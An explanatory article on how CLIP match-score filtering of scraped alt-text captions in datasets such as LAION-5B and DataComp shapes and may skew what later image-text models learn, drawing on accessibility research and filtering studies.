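# How model-based filtering of scraped captions shapes what later models learn

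## How a scraped caption becomes training data

Image-text models are machine-learning systems trained on images paired with text. Some sort or search photographs, some generate images from a written request, and some answer questions about an image. They need hundreds of millions of examples or more, far more than anyone could pay people to label, so their builders take the pairs from the web. The text is usually the image's alt text, which the page's HTML includes as a substitute for the image, chiefly for people who use screen readers. In a dataset, the text paired with an image is called its caption, whatever its source.

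Many scraped captions fit their images badly. Dataset builders often use an earlier model, usually CLIP (released by OpenAI in 2021), to score how well each caption matches its image, and they discard the low-scoring pairs. The earlier model is the filter model, and any model trained on the remaining pairs is a successor model. But CLIP has its own gaps and biases. If it gives lower scores to pictures of certain people or places, successor models are trained on fewer of those pictures, even though no one decided to reduce their number.

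### From web page to training set

A small pottery shop might have a photograph of a woman at a market stall on its website. The image tag in the page's code holds the address of the picture file and, in this example, the alt text "handmade clay pots, free delivery". Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives the web in roughly monthly snapshots of about 3 billion pages each. If its crawler visits the shop's page, the image tag ends up in the archive's metadata.

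LAION, a German non-profit, built its largest dataset from that archive, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. LAION's software searched the metadata for image tags with alt text, which excluded pictures without any. A language detector sorted the captions into English, other languages and undetermined. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the pictures from their addresses. LAION discarded captions of fewer than five characters, files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and images that were redundant, oversized or possibly malicious. The pottery photograph passes all of these checks because none of them compares the picture with its caption.

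CLIP compares the photograph with the caption by turning each into a list of numbers. The pair's match score measures how close the two lists are. If the score falls below a fixed threshold, the filter discards the pair. Otherwise, the photograph's address, caption and score go into the dataset, and anyone training a model on it downloads the photograph again from the shop's site. No person looks at the photograph at any point. For LAION-5B, filtering by match score cut a raw pool of about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion.

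### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

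Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the photograph's was (3, 4). The caption "woman selling pots" might have the vector (4, 3). The products add up to 24, both arrows have length 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. "Free delivery" might have the vector (4, −3), which gives 12 − 12 = 0 and a score of 0. The shop's actual caption, part description and part sales talk, might land at (1, 0) and score 0.6. Whether the photograph survives then depends on where the builders put the threshold. (Real scores run much lower than these; LAION-5B's threshold for English captions was 0.28.)

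The directions of the arrows come from training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. For every image in a batch the model had to pick out the caption that came with it, and for every caption the right image. This is contrastive training. The penalty for image i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

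where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ, the temperature, is a number that sets how sharply differences in score count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. CLIP's full loss averages this penalty over the images in the batch, does the same in the other direction, from captions to images, and takes the mean of the two. With only two captions to choose from, scoring 0.96 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give the right caption a probability of 72%. At 0.07, where CLIP's training started, the probability is above 99.999%.

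Training adjusts both networks to lower the penalty, which pulls the arrows of real pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A pair counts as "right" simply because its image and text appeared together on the web. If web pages often attach a misleading phrase to a certain kind of picture, a model that matches the phrase to those pictures gets a lower penalty than one that doesn't.

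### The datasets and the models trained on them

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and names from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Most replications of CLIP therefore rely on open datasets, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, and the LAION family is the most common choice. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) introduced the first large dataset in that family and set its image-text similarity threshold after looking at samples.

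The other main source is *DataComp*, a benchmark in which researchers compete to choose the best training data. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion. After removing unsafe material and near-copies of test images, they drew a random sample of 12.8 billion pairs, blurred the faces, and released it as CommonPool. From it they selected their own best training set, DataComp-1B.

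| Dataset | Pairs | How the builders chose them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's training data (2021, unreleased) | 400 million | Text search with 500,000 queries |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 413 million | CLIP match score |
| LAION-5B (2022) | 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion English | CLIP match score |
| CommonPool (2023) | 12.8 billion | Safety checks and removal of test images; no match-score threshold |
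| DataComp-1B (2023) | 1.4 billion | CLIP match score, plus resemblance to the images of a standard test |

CommonPool is especially useful for studying filters because anyone can compare the pairs that went into a filter with the pairs that came out. LAION published only the pairs that survived. CommonPool is still not a pure sample of the web, because a classifier removed explicit images from it. That classifier worked from CLIP's vectors, so CLIP had some influence even on the raw pool.

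Several well-known image generators were trained on these datasets. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, which is publicly available, learned from subsets of LAION-5B, and Google's Imagen learned partly from LAION-400M. Midjourney, a commercial generator, was also trained in part on LAION-5B, according to *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp). Schuhmann and colleagues, who built LAION-5B, had recommended it for academic research only. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 after an outside investigation found images of child sexual abuse in it. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP puts every deployed use out of scope, and *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that using CLIP to filter training data for a deployed model is itself a deployed use.

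It is much harder to say what today's leading models learn from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a billion images and lists captions and alt text among the crawled material, which it describes as "filtered for quality and safety" without naming a filter model. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also reports more than a billion images and says that "low quality" ones were removed, but it identifies neither the datasets nor the method. This is typical of the industry. AI companies again tended to score poorly on training data in the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades them on disclosure. Nearly all the direct evidence about filtering therefore concerns open datasets and the models that researchers trained on them. Applying it to the newest commercial systems means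 assuming that those companies filter similarly, which outsiders cannot check.

### Why builders filter

The case for filtering is strong because raw pairs include spam, boilerplate, duplicates and captions that have nothing to do with the image. There are too many pairs to check by hand. Buschek and Thorp calculate that a person working a normal week would need 781 years to look at every image in LAION-5B for one second each, and the raw pool was more than eight times as large as that filtered dataset.

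Models trained on filtered data also perform better, at least on the usual tests. The main test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. A CLIP-type model can classify these photographs without having trained on ImageNet, by picking the category name whose vector is closest to the image's. Gadre and colleagues kept the training code and computing budget fixed and changed only the data. A model trained on all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool classified 72.3% of the images correctly. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest match scores raised this to 76.4%, and training on DataComp-1B raised it to 79.2%, which is 3.7 points above OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. Random subsets of the pool did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept rather than from the smaller number of pairs.

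Part of the gain to 79.2% on ImageNet probably comes from choosing data to suit the test, because DataComp-1B's builders combined the match score with a second filter that kept images resembling ImageNet's own. But the average over 38 tests also rose, from 62.1% to 66.3%. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) used a better filter to reach 81.4% on ImageNet with a model of the same size. They also note that most large public image-text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, depend on OpenAI's CLIP, which means that any skew in that model could affect much later work.

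Google researchers had earlier argued for skipping most of this cleaning. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt text. They filtered the text only with simple rules, such as dropping any alt text that was shared by more than ten images, shorter than three words or longer than twenty. ALIGN scored 76.4% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for the best CLIP model of the time. They reasoned that enough data makes up for noise, and tested this at small scale by having models find the right caption for an image. A model trained on 3 million carefully cleaned pairs ranked a right caption first 18.9% of the time. Models trained on noisy pairs did so 8.1% of the time with 3 million pairs, 15.8% with 6 million and 23.8% with 12 million. Birhane, Prabhu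 and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, objected that this "scale beats noise" view presents careful curation as a mere obstacle to growth.

The results from ALIGN and DataComp are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Jia and colleagues compared a small clean dataset with a larger noisy one, and the larger one gave better results once it was four times the size. Gadre and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of computing on a fixed pool, where noisy pairs take up training steps that could have gone to good pairs. A builder who has already scraped most of the available web is in DataComp's position, which partly explains why filtering became standard. ALIGN still shows that a strong model can be trained without a filter model.

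### The argument in six premises

None of these tests asks whose pictures the filter threw away. The argument that filtering passes a filter model's biases and gaps on to later models has six premises:

1. People wrote most web captions for some purpose other than describing the image.
2. A match score reflects what the filter model learned from its own training data, which is neither truth nor usefulness.
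3. Filtering by match score therefore removes some people and places at a higher rate than others.
4. Successor models recognise the removed things less well.
5. Successor models also portray people differently.
6. When successors go on to select data for the models after them, the effect compounds.

Each premise needs its own evidence, since it can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A filter might judge captions badly but make errors at the same rate for every group. It might remove one group's pictures at twice the usual rate and still leave enough, in a dataset of a billion pairs, for a later model to learn from. The inference from recognition to portrayal is even weaker. Fewer pictures of a group could make a model's depictions of it cruder, but a filter that discarded insulting captions would have the opposite effect.

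The last three premises concern inheritance. Inheritance here means that the filter model's own skews make a successor model differ from one trained without that filter. CLIP and its successors all learned from the web, so a prejudice they share may have reached each of them directly, and finding it in both is no evidence about the filter. The proper test is to train two models from the same raw pool with the same code and computing budget, one on the pairs the filter kept and one on unfiltered pairs. A third model, trained on a random subset as large as the filtered set, shows how much of the difference comes from having fewer pairs. Some of the remaining difference may come from removing real junk, which almost any competent filter would do, so the best evidence also compares filter models with different skews. The unfiltered model is only a baseline, because the raw pool has biases of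 its own and a filter could reduce some of them.

Inheritance differs from distillation and model collapse, two better-known ways one model can shape another. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model by training on its outputs, such as its answers or probabilities. A filter model only gives a yes or no for each pair, and the successor learns from pictures and words that were already on the web. Model collapse is the decay that occurs when successive generations of models train on material generated by earlier models. Filtering requires no generated material, and its effects can appear in the first successor.

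## What web captions are written for

The first premise is that people wrote most web captions for some purpose other than describing the image. Most captions are scraped alt text, so much of the evidence comes from accessibility research, which is usually about whether alt text serves blind readers. That research mostly supports the premise. It also shows that captions written for another purpose can still describe the image, as when a shop writing for a search engine names what is in the picture.

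### What alt text should do

The HTML Standard, the specification for web pages, has a general rule that replacing every image with its alt text should not change the meaning of the page (WHATWG, 2026). It suggests that writers imagine reading the page to someone over the phone without mentioning that there is a picture. Alt text is therefore a replacement for the image, which is not quite the same as a description of it. In one of the standard's examples, a story places the reader in a field west of a house and includes a picture of the house. "The house is white, with a boarded front door" is good alt text because it continues the story, while "A white house, with a boarded front door" is bad because it breaks the flow of the surrounding sentences.

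A model could learn the same thing from either version, so the distinction hardly matters for a dataset there, but in other cases it matters a good deal. If a heading is a picture of the words "Earth Day" in letters covered with flowers, WHATWG's correct alt text is "Earth Day", with no mention of flowers. For a logo at the top of a page, the alt text is the company's name. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main accessibility guidelines, likewise says in its *Images Tutorial* that the text for a printer icon on a button should give the button's function and not describe the icon.

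W3C condenses its advice into a decision tree. A writer checks whether the image contains text, whether it adds meaning to the page and whether it is purely decorative, and each answer leads to a different kind of alt text. *Create Helpful Image Descriptions with the W3C's Alt Text Decision Tree* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2024) applies the tree to a photograph of a bronze statue on a page about an archaeological dig. The photograph contains no text but adds meaning, so it needs a brief description. The foundation suggests "An image of a bronze statuette" and leaves the details to the article. AUCD, an American network of university disability centres, gives similar advice for graphs. If the page gives the numbers elsewhere, the alt text can be as short as "Graph showing patient recovery rates".

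Many images should have an empty alt attribute, written alt="", which lets a screen reader skip them. W3C's *Decorative Images* recommends it for borders, for pictures that only add atmosphere, and for pictures that the adjacent text already describes, such as a photograph of a sleeping dog. In one of WHATWG's examples, a portrait of the music-hall singer Marie Lloyd has empty alt text and appears next to a paragraph that names her. LAION skipped pictures without any text, so if a page had followed this example, its portrait of Lloyd would have been left out of LAION-5B.

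The right alt text also depends on the page. In W3C's example, the type of bird in a photograph may hardly matter on a website about parks but may be worth describing on a website about birds. Image-text datasets generally keep the picture and its alt text but drop the rest of the page, so someone who later sees a photograph of a heron captioned "bird" cannot tell whether the writer was careless or chose a caption that suited a page about parks. W3C's *Tips and Tricks* also recommends describing the image's purpose as concisely as possible, so even conscientious alt text leaves out most of what a sighted person would see.

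### Descriptions and printed captions

Another kind of text is the line that newspapers and encyclopedias print under a picture for people who can already see it. This line is usually called a caption, but "printed caption" avoids confusion with the captions in datasets.

In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) argued that computer scientists had confused descriptions with captions. A description replaces an image, while a printed caption assumes that the reader can see the image and adds something to it. Their example is a photograph from Wikipedia's article on bananas, with the alt text "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas". The printed caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety on the world market, and gives almost no visual detail. Both texts are accurate and useful, but a blind reader who got only the printed caption would not know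 what the photograph showed.

To measure how descriptions differ from printed captions, Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both. A description and a caption for the same image were more similar in meaning than a randomly matched pair, but the descriptions used more adjectives and common nouns, and the captions used more proper nouns. The most frequent phrases in the descriptions included "white shirt", "baseball cap" and "dark hair", while those in the captions included "San Francisco", "Tour de France" and "19th century". Kreiss and colleagues also cite earlier work in which proper nouns made up 20% of the captions in New York Times articles and were absent from MS-COCO, a dataset for which paid workers described photographs without any context.

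A model trained on descriptions should therefore learn more about how things look, and one trained on printed captions more about names, places and dates. Kreiss and colleagues classify large alt-text datasets as collections of descriptions because alt text is meant to replace images. Their own work on Wikipedia suggests that alt text does not always serve that purpose. They had to exclude alt texts that consisted of a file name, the words "alt text", or an instruction to see the printed caption, so they measured only alt text by people who had made some effort.

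### How much alt text there is, and how good

*The WebAIM Million* is the best-known regular count of missing alt text. Each year WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million leading websites. In the first edition, 33.6% of images had no alt text (WebAIM, 2019). The share had fallen to 21.6% in the 2024 edition (WebAIM, 2024) and 18.5% in the 2025 edition (WebAIM, 2025). WebAIM does not count an empty alt attribute as missing, because it may be the correct choice.

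In WebAIM's newest survey, run in February 2026, the average home page had 66.6 images, and more than one in four of these had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*). *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* (Wissiak) reports that 10.8% of the images with alt text had text that was questionable (such as "image", "blank" or a file name) or that repeated something nearby. Lancaster and Cutmore add that the share of images with no alt text was slightly lower than in 2025. Together, these figures imply that between 16% and 18.5% of images had no alt text.

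HTTP Archive (2025), a project that records how developers build websites, found in its July 2025 crawl that 13–14% of images had no alt attribute and another 30% had an empty one. About 56% therefore had any text that a dataset builder could scrape. About half of all images had either an empty attribute or fewer than ten characters of text.

Alt text is much less common where ordinary users add the pictures. Kreiss and colleagues sampled 10,000 articles from English Wikipedia in 2020 and estimated that about 91% of images had a printed caption but only 6% had alt text. They suggest that people neglect alt text partly because most readers never see it. Gleason and colleagues (2019) found alt text on about 0.1% of the images in a sample of 9.2 million tweets. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, estimates that under 40% of images across the web have alt text.

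| Count | What it covered | Share with alt text |
|---|---|---|
| WebAIM, 2025 | Images on a million leading home pages | 81.5%, including empty alt text |
| HTTP Archive, July 2025 | Images in a very large crawl of websites | 86–87% including empty alt text, about 56% without it |
| Knowing Machines | Images across the web | Under 40% |
| Kreiss and colleagues, 2020 | Images in English Wikipedia articles | About 6% |
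| Gleason and colleagues, 2019 | Images in a sample of tweets | About 0.1% |

Most of the gap between these numbers comes from what each group counted. Professionals build most leading home pages, often with software that fills in the alt attribute or prompts for it, and WebAIM gives credit for an empty attribute. Volunteers who add pictures to Wikipedia have an optional box for this text, which few people will ever read.

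None of these counts measures the quality of the text. An automated checker can detect that alt text exists and isn't just the word "image", but it cannot judge whether the text fits the picture. *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs* (2024) ran a checker on 19,997 academic papers, and 8.5% passed its test for alt text. The researchers could extract the alt text from 1,536 of the passing papers, and when they read it, they found useful descriptions of the figures in only five. Scientific figures need much more explanation than snapshots do, so alt text on the web as a whole is probably better than this, but passing a checker is still weak evidence of quality.

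### Who writes it, and why

Some alt text is effectively written by software rather than a person. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because authoring software inserted the file name. "IMG_2041.jpg" is long enough to pass LAION's five-character rule. The choice of software can make a large difference. In *Wagtail accessibility statistics for GAAD 2026*, Colas (2026) examined more than 7,000 websites built with Wagtail, a content management system. File names served as alt text for 13.7% of the images that editors managed through Wagtail, down from 29.9% in an earlier count. Colas, who works on Wagtail, credits new alt-text tools in the software. Some other systems now offer alt text drafted by AI.

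SlidePlayer, Pinterest and Shopify, three large sources of LAION-5B's pairs, illustrate other motives. Buschek and Thorp singled them out in an investigation published by Knowing Machines. SlidePlayer hosts slide presentations and seems to fill in alt text automatically with the words on each slide. Pinterest, where people collect pictures on themed boards, generates the captions on its pages from alt text, so users learned to write some before they pinned an image. Shopify provides the software behind many online shops, and shopkeepers often write with their Google ranking in mind. All three sites host many images and attach text to an unusually high share of them, so LAION's method favoured sites like these over sites with as many pictures but less text.

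Writing for search engines is a recognised use of alt text. W3C lists search indexing among the benefits of text alternatives, alongside the benefits to people who use screen readers. But there is some reason to doubt that shops are thinking mainly of blind customers. WebAIM's 2025 survey found an average of 69.6 detectable accessibility errors on Shopify home pages, against 51 for the whole sample, and shopping sites did worse than any other category. (Those totals include every kind of error, above all text in faint colours, so they say little about alt text specifically.)

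To see how much purpose changes the text, take the photograph from the pottery shop again and suppose that the woman at the stall wears a green headscarf and is holding up a bowl. Three websites use the picture, with these invented alt texts:

- The pottery shop: "Handmade terracotta bowl, 20 cm, dishwasher safe"
- A travel agency: "Cheap flights to Marrakesh, Morocco holidays"
- A local newspaper: "Fatima Alaoui, in a green headscarf, holds up a bowl at her stall"

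A blind reader would learn that there is a person in the picture only from the newspaper's version. The shop's version describes the bowl accurately but omits the person holding it. The travel agency's version describes nothing visible, although a model could still learn from it to associate women in headscarves at market stalls with cheap holidays in Morocco. CLIP's training would treat all three pairs as equally correct.

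### Describing people

Writers disagree about whether alt text should mention a person's race, gender, age or disability, and much of the practical advice is to leave these out unless they matter to the page. Accessible Web, which sells accessibility services, advises against "irrelevant demographic information". AUCD's model alt text for a photograph is "Doctor examining a patient", which doesn't describe either person's appearance. WHATWG's alt text for a photograph of the American politician Barney Frank mentions a suit and glasses.

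The argument for this restraint is that writers may guess wrong, and that mentioning someone's race needlessly can suggest that it explains something. But leaving these details out also keeps blind readers from learning what sighted readers can see. If a charity's website shows only white doctors and black patients, a blind visitor who reads "Doctor examining a patient" ten times misses a pattern that a sighted visitor can notice.

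Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 people who were blind or had low vision about what they wanted from descriptions of images in seven settings, including news, online shopping and dating sites, and found that their preferences varied with the setting. Kreiss and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a later study by Stangl's group. A description of politicians in a news photograph should name them and say what they are doing, as well as cover what is visible.

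In *"It's Complicated"*, Bennett and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary, or transgender. The participants relied on descriptions of other people, and descriptions written by others could misrepresent them. The interviews covered race, gender and disability, and Bennett and colleagues concluded that writers need to consider when such details are relevant and what harm a wrong description could do. This is sensible advice for someone who knows the person in the photograph, but much less useful to a shop uploading 500 product pictures.

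Describing a person's race, gender or age is even harder for software than for a human writer. Hanley and colleagues (2021) compared how Facebook's policies for automated alt text and museums' practices for staff-written descriptions handle such categories. Museum staff can sometimes find out how the subject of a portrait identified, but software usually has only the pixels, so it has to either guess or omit the category. The researchers found no easy way for a company to avoid this dilemma.

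Captions therefore give a dataset a patchy record of people's appearance. The frequent phrases in Concadia's descriptions suggest that writers mention clothing and hair quite often. They probably mention race and disability mainly when they find them notable, which depends on what they consider normal. If people write "doctor" for a white doctor and "Black doctor" for a Black one, a model will learn to connect the word "doctor" on its own with white doctors, even if every caption is true. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured, as the coverage surveys did not count how often alt text mentions race, or for whom.

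### What scraped captions over-represent

Commercial captions, however, often name what is visible. A shop selling red leather boots has good reason to write "red leather boots", because that kind of text ranks well in search results and appeals to customers.

The objection is right about a large part of the web. ALIGN, Google's model trained on barely cleaned alt text, could not have matched CLIP on ImageNet if alt text were mostly unrelated to its images. So the premise is wrong if it means that web captions are uninformative. It holds up better as stated, as a claim about purpose, because a caption's purpose still affects which parts of a picture it mentions. The pottery shop has a reason to name the bowl it is selling, but not the woman in the photograph. ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and everyday objects, which sellers and hobbyists have reason to name, so a good score on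 them is little evidence that captions cover people or backgrounds equally well.

A dataset of alt text is therefore skewed before any filter model scores it. It probably over-represents goods for sale, images that are mostly words (such as slides), and other material from platforms that fill in alt text automatically or give users a reason to write it. It probably contains few pictures that people share with friends on social media, and few pictures that a page's own text already describes.

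Differences in accessibility may also partly explain why about 40% of LAION-5B's pairs have English captions, though this is less certain. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, English-language home pages averaged 39.8 detectable accessibility errors, against 84.6 for Russian and 86.4 for Korean. If alt text follows the same pattern, Russian and Korean pages will have supplied fewer usable captions per image. But WebAIM did not publish missing alt text by language in that comparison, and half of its home pages were in English, so the number of English pages may explain most of the imbalance.

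Even without a filter, a model would probably train on many more captioned images of bowls than of potters. A filter could make that imbalance worse, for example by scoring plain product names higher than sentences about people. It could also reduce the imbalance, since a competent filter should discard "Cheap flights to Marrakesh" and keep the newspaper's caption.

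## What an image-text match score measures

A filter keeps a pair because its match score is high, and a high score could mean several different things:

- The caption is true of the image.
- The caption is useful to someone who cannot see the image.
- The pair is good training data.
- The pair resembles the pairs that the filter model learned from.

CLIP was trained only to pick out the text that web pages tend to attach to a given picture. According to premise 2, its score measures how closely a caption resembles such text, not whether the caption is true or useful. The evidence supports this premise fairly well for usefulness but less well for truth, because CLIP is good at detecting captions that have nothing to do with their images.

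Invented captions for the pottery photograph illustrate the difference. "Woman selling clay pots" is true, would help a blind reader, and is probably close to many captions in CLIP's training data. The newspaper's caption, which names Fatima Alaoui and mentions the green headscarf, is just as true and more useful. But CLIP probably never learned what Alaoui looks like, so the name may lower the score. If CLIP had trained on many similar pictures from Marrakesh, "Woman selling pots in Marrakesh" might score well even if the stall was in Tunis.

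### Where the cutoff falls

LAION's builders set a fixed score threshold, while DataComp's builders chose what share of the pool to keep. Hong and colleagues list the cutoffs that DataComp's rule produced with a smaller version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14). Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower threshold for captions in languages other than English.

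| Dataset | Rule | Lowest score kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Fixed threshold | 0.30 |
| LAION-5B, English captions | Fixed threshold | 0.28 |
| LAION-5B, other captions | Fixed threshold, multilingual CLIP | 0.26 |
| DataComp, smaller CLIP | Top 30% of the pool | 0.281 |
| DataComp, larger CLIP | Top 30% of the pool | 0.243 |

DataComp applied the same rule to the same pool to get both cutoffs, so the gap between them comes from the models. CLIP's training penalty depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose one model gives a right caption 0.30 and a wrong one 0.10, while another gives them 0.25 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.07, both models assign the right caption a probability of about 95%, so the penalty is the same. But a filter with a threshold of 0.28 would keep the image and its right caption if it used the first model and discard them if it used the second. Scores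 from different models therefore cannot be compared.

Small changes to a threshold also have large effects. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of LAION-5B's pairs score within 0.01 of the cutoff. Raising the threshold by that amount would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, more than twice as many as CLIP was trained on.

This matters less if the pairs near the cutoff resemble all the others, since moving the threshold would then change little besides the dataset's size. But if CLIP scores some kinds of picture even slightly lower than others, the filter can exclude many more of them. Suppose a group's scores were distributed like those of LAION-5B as a whole, except that a skew in CLIP lowered each by 0.01. The group would lose about 16% of the pairs that would otherwise have passed.

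### Truth

Match scores do contain information about truth. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, tested CLIPScore, a measure of caption quality based on the match score. Descriptions that people had written for an image averaged 0.73. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, the average fell to 0.43. (These numbers are far above the dataset thresholds, presumably because the standard version of CLIPScore multiplies the match score by 2.5. If so, they correspond to match scores of about 0.29 and 0.17, and an average true description would narrowly miss LAION-400M's threshold.)

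Completely mismatched captions also seem to be rare in filtered data. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2024) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that only 3.7% had captions unrelated to the image. In most of these, the image link no longer worked.

CLIP is less reliable when a false caption is close to the truth. Birhane and colleagues wrote two captions for a photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" at 0.28 and a caption that called Collins "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" at 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold of 0.30 would have discarded the correct caption and kept the sexist one.

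The other example uses Barack Obama's official portrait from 2012. A caption that described him as a former president of the United States scored below 0.30. A caption that repeated the conspiracy theory about his birth, calling him an "illegal president" born in Kenya, scored above 0.30.

Birhane and colleagues invented these captions to probe the model, so they show that the filter can prefer a false caption to a true one, but not how often this happens on real web pages. Birhane and colleagues emphasize how easily they found such cases, which they attribute to strong false associations in CLIP. But someone free to write any caption could probably find a few failures in any imperfect model.

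The astronaut captions also differ in more than one word. The "housewife" caption mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, which are both visible and may have raised its score more than "housewife" lowered it. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would have been a cleaner test. Similarly, "a former president" fits several people, while the conspiracy theory is about Obama in particular and probably appears next to his picture on many web pages. The Obama case is therefore a plausible example of a score that reflects how closely an image and caption resemble pairs found on the web, rather than whether the caption is true.

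OpenAI published a demonstration of CLIP that used a handful of stock images with short descriptions. When Birhane and colleagues reran it, several reasonably accurate descriptions scored below 0.30. A filter with that threshold would have discarded these pairs, even though OpenAI had picked them to show what CLIP could do.

### Usefulness

Kreiss and colleagues also tested directly whether match scores track what blind readers want. They paired 18 images with the opening paragraphs of 17 Wikipedia articles, so that each image appeared in three contexts. For example, a photograph of a church appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions of the images in these contexts.

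Sixteen people who were blind or had low vision then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings for each. They scored each description's overall quality, how well they could imagine the image from it, and whether it included relevant details and left out irrelevant ones. Fifty-nine sighted people answered similar questions before and after seeing the image.

The two groups' ratings agreed fairly well. Among the blind and low-vision participants, a description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how easily they could imagine the image. But CLIPScore did not correlate significantly with any of the ratings. Its correlation with overall quality was 0.075 for blind and low-vision participants and 0.139 for sighted participants who had seen the image, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

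A match score cannot take the page into account, because CLIP receives only the image and the caption. One of the study's images shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A careful description of the gazebo is useful in the article on gazebos and unhelpful in the article on sculpture, but it gets the same score in both. When Kreiss and colleagues changed the formula to include the article's text, the correlations with overall quality rose to 0.201 and 0.331. CLIP also crops images to the centre and cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or parts of words). Any detail after that has no effect on the score, although the blind and low-vision participants tended to prefer longer descriptions.

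The study used only 68 descriptions, so its result for blind and low-vision participants is compatible with a true correlation of around 0.3. All the descriptions were also sincere attempts to help, so the test could not show whether CLIP separates them from spam or file names, which it probably does to some extent. The result is best read as applying to captions that are already true. Among those, the score seems to be a poor predictor of which ones a blind reader would prefer.

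Someone who only wants to train a model could reasonably reply that this doesn't matter, because a dataset has no blind readers and a model could learn what a gazebo looks like from the description that the sculpture article's readers found unhelpful. For that purpose, the match score should be judged as a guide to training data.

### Training value and printed words

The score does fairly well on that standard, as the DataComp results showed. But a stricter threshold is not always better. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's rules for English captions to the same pool, only about 10% of the pairs survived, and accuracy on ImageNet was 75.5%, slightly below the 76.4% from keeping the top 30%. (The comparison is imperfect, because LAION's rules also involve a language filter.)

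A model that is better at matching images with captions is not necessarily a better filter. Schuhmann and colleagues used the smaller CLIP to filter LAION-5B and expected a larger one to produce cleaner data. *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023) compared several filter models on DataComp's smallest pool, keeping the top 30% of pairs each time. Models trained on data filtered with the smaller CLIP averaged 17.1% across the benchmark's tests, compared with 16.6% for the larger CLIP and 15.4% for a much larger model of the same type. All the scores are low because the pool is small, and the ranking might change with more data.

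The mismatch arises partly because CLIP can recognise text in images. If a caption repeats the words printed in a picture, CLIP can match the two without recognising anything else. Buschek and Thorp found that LAION-5B pairs scoring above 0.46, an extremely high score for that dataset, were mostly images whose printed words repeated the alt text. A SlidePlayer slide captioned with its own words is close to an ideal pair by this measure.

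Maini and colleagues measured how common such pairs are in their sample of 500:

| What in the image matched the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The things it showed, with no printed words | 46.7% |
| The things it showed, with unrelated printed words | 9.8% |
| Both the things it showed and its printed words | 19.1% |
| Only its printed words | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In about 40% of the pairs, words printed in the image matched the caption, and in half of those, nothing else in the image did. This group includes many book covers. A caption that repeats a novel's title can be accurate and still teach a model only to read the title.

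Maini and colleagues measured how much harm these pairs do by adding different kinds of pairs to a small training set. Pictures in which only the printed words matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as pictures with wrong captions. Pictures that also showed what the caption described helped as much as pictures without any words, so removing every image with text would throw away useful data.

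T-MARS is designed to keep words in an image from affecting its match score. A text detector finds the areas that contain words, without reading them, and T-MARS paints over those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores the altered image against the original caption, and the filter discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The later model trains on the original versions of the remaining images, including their words.

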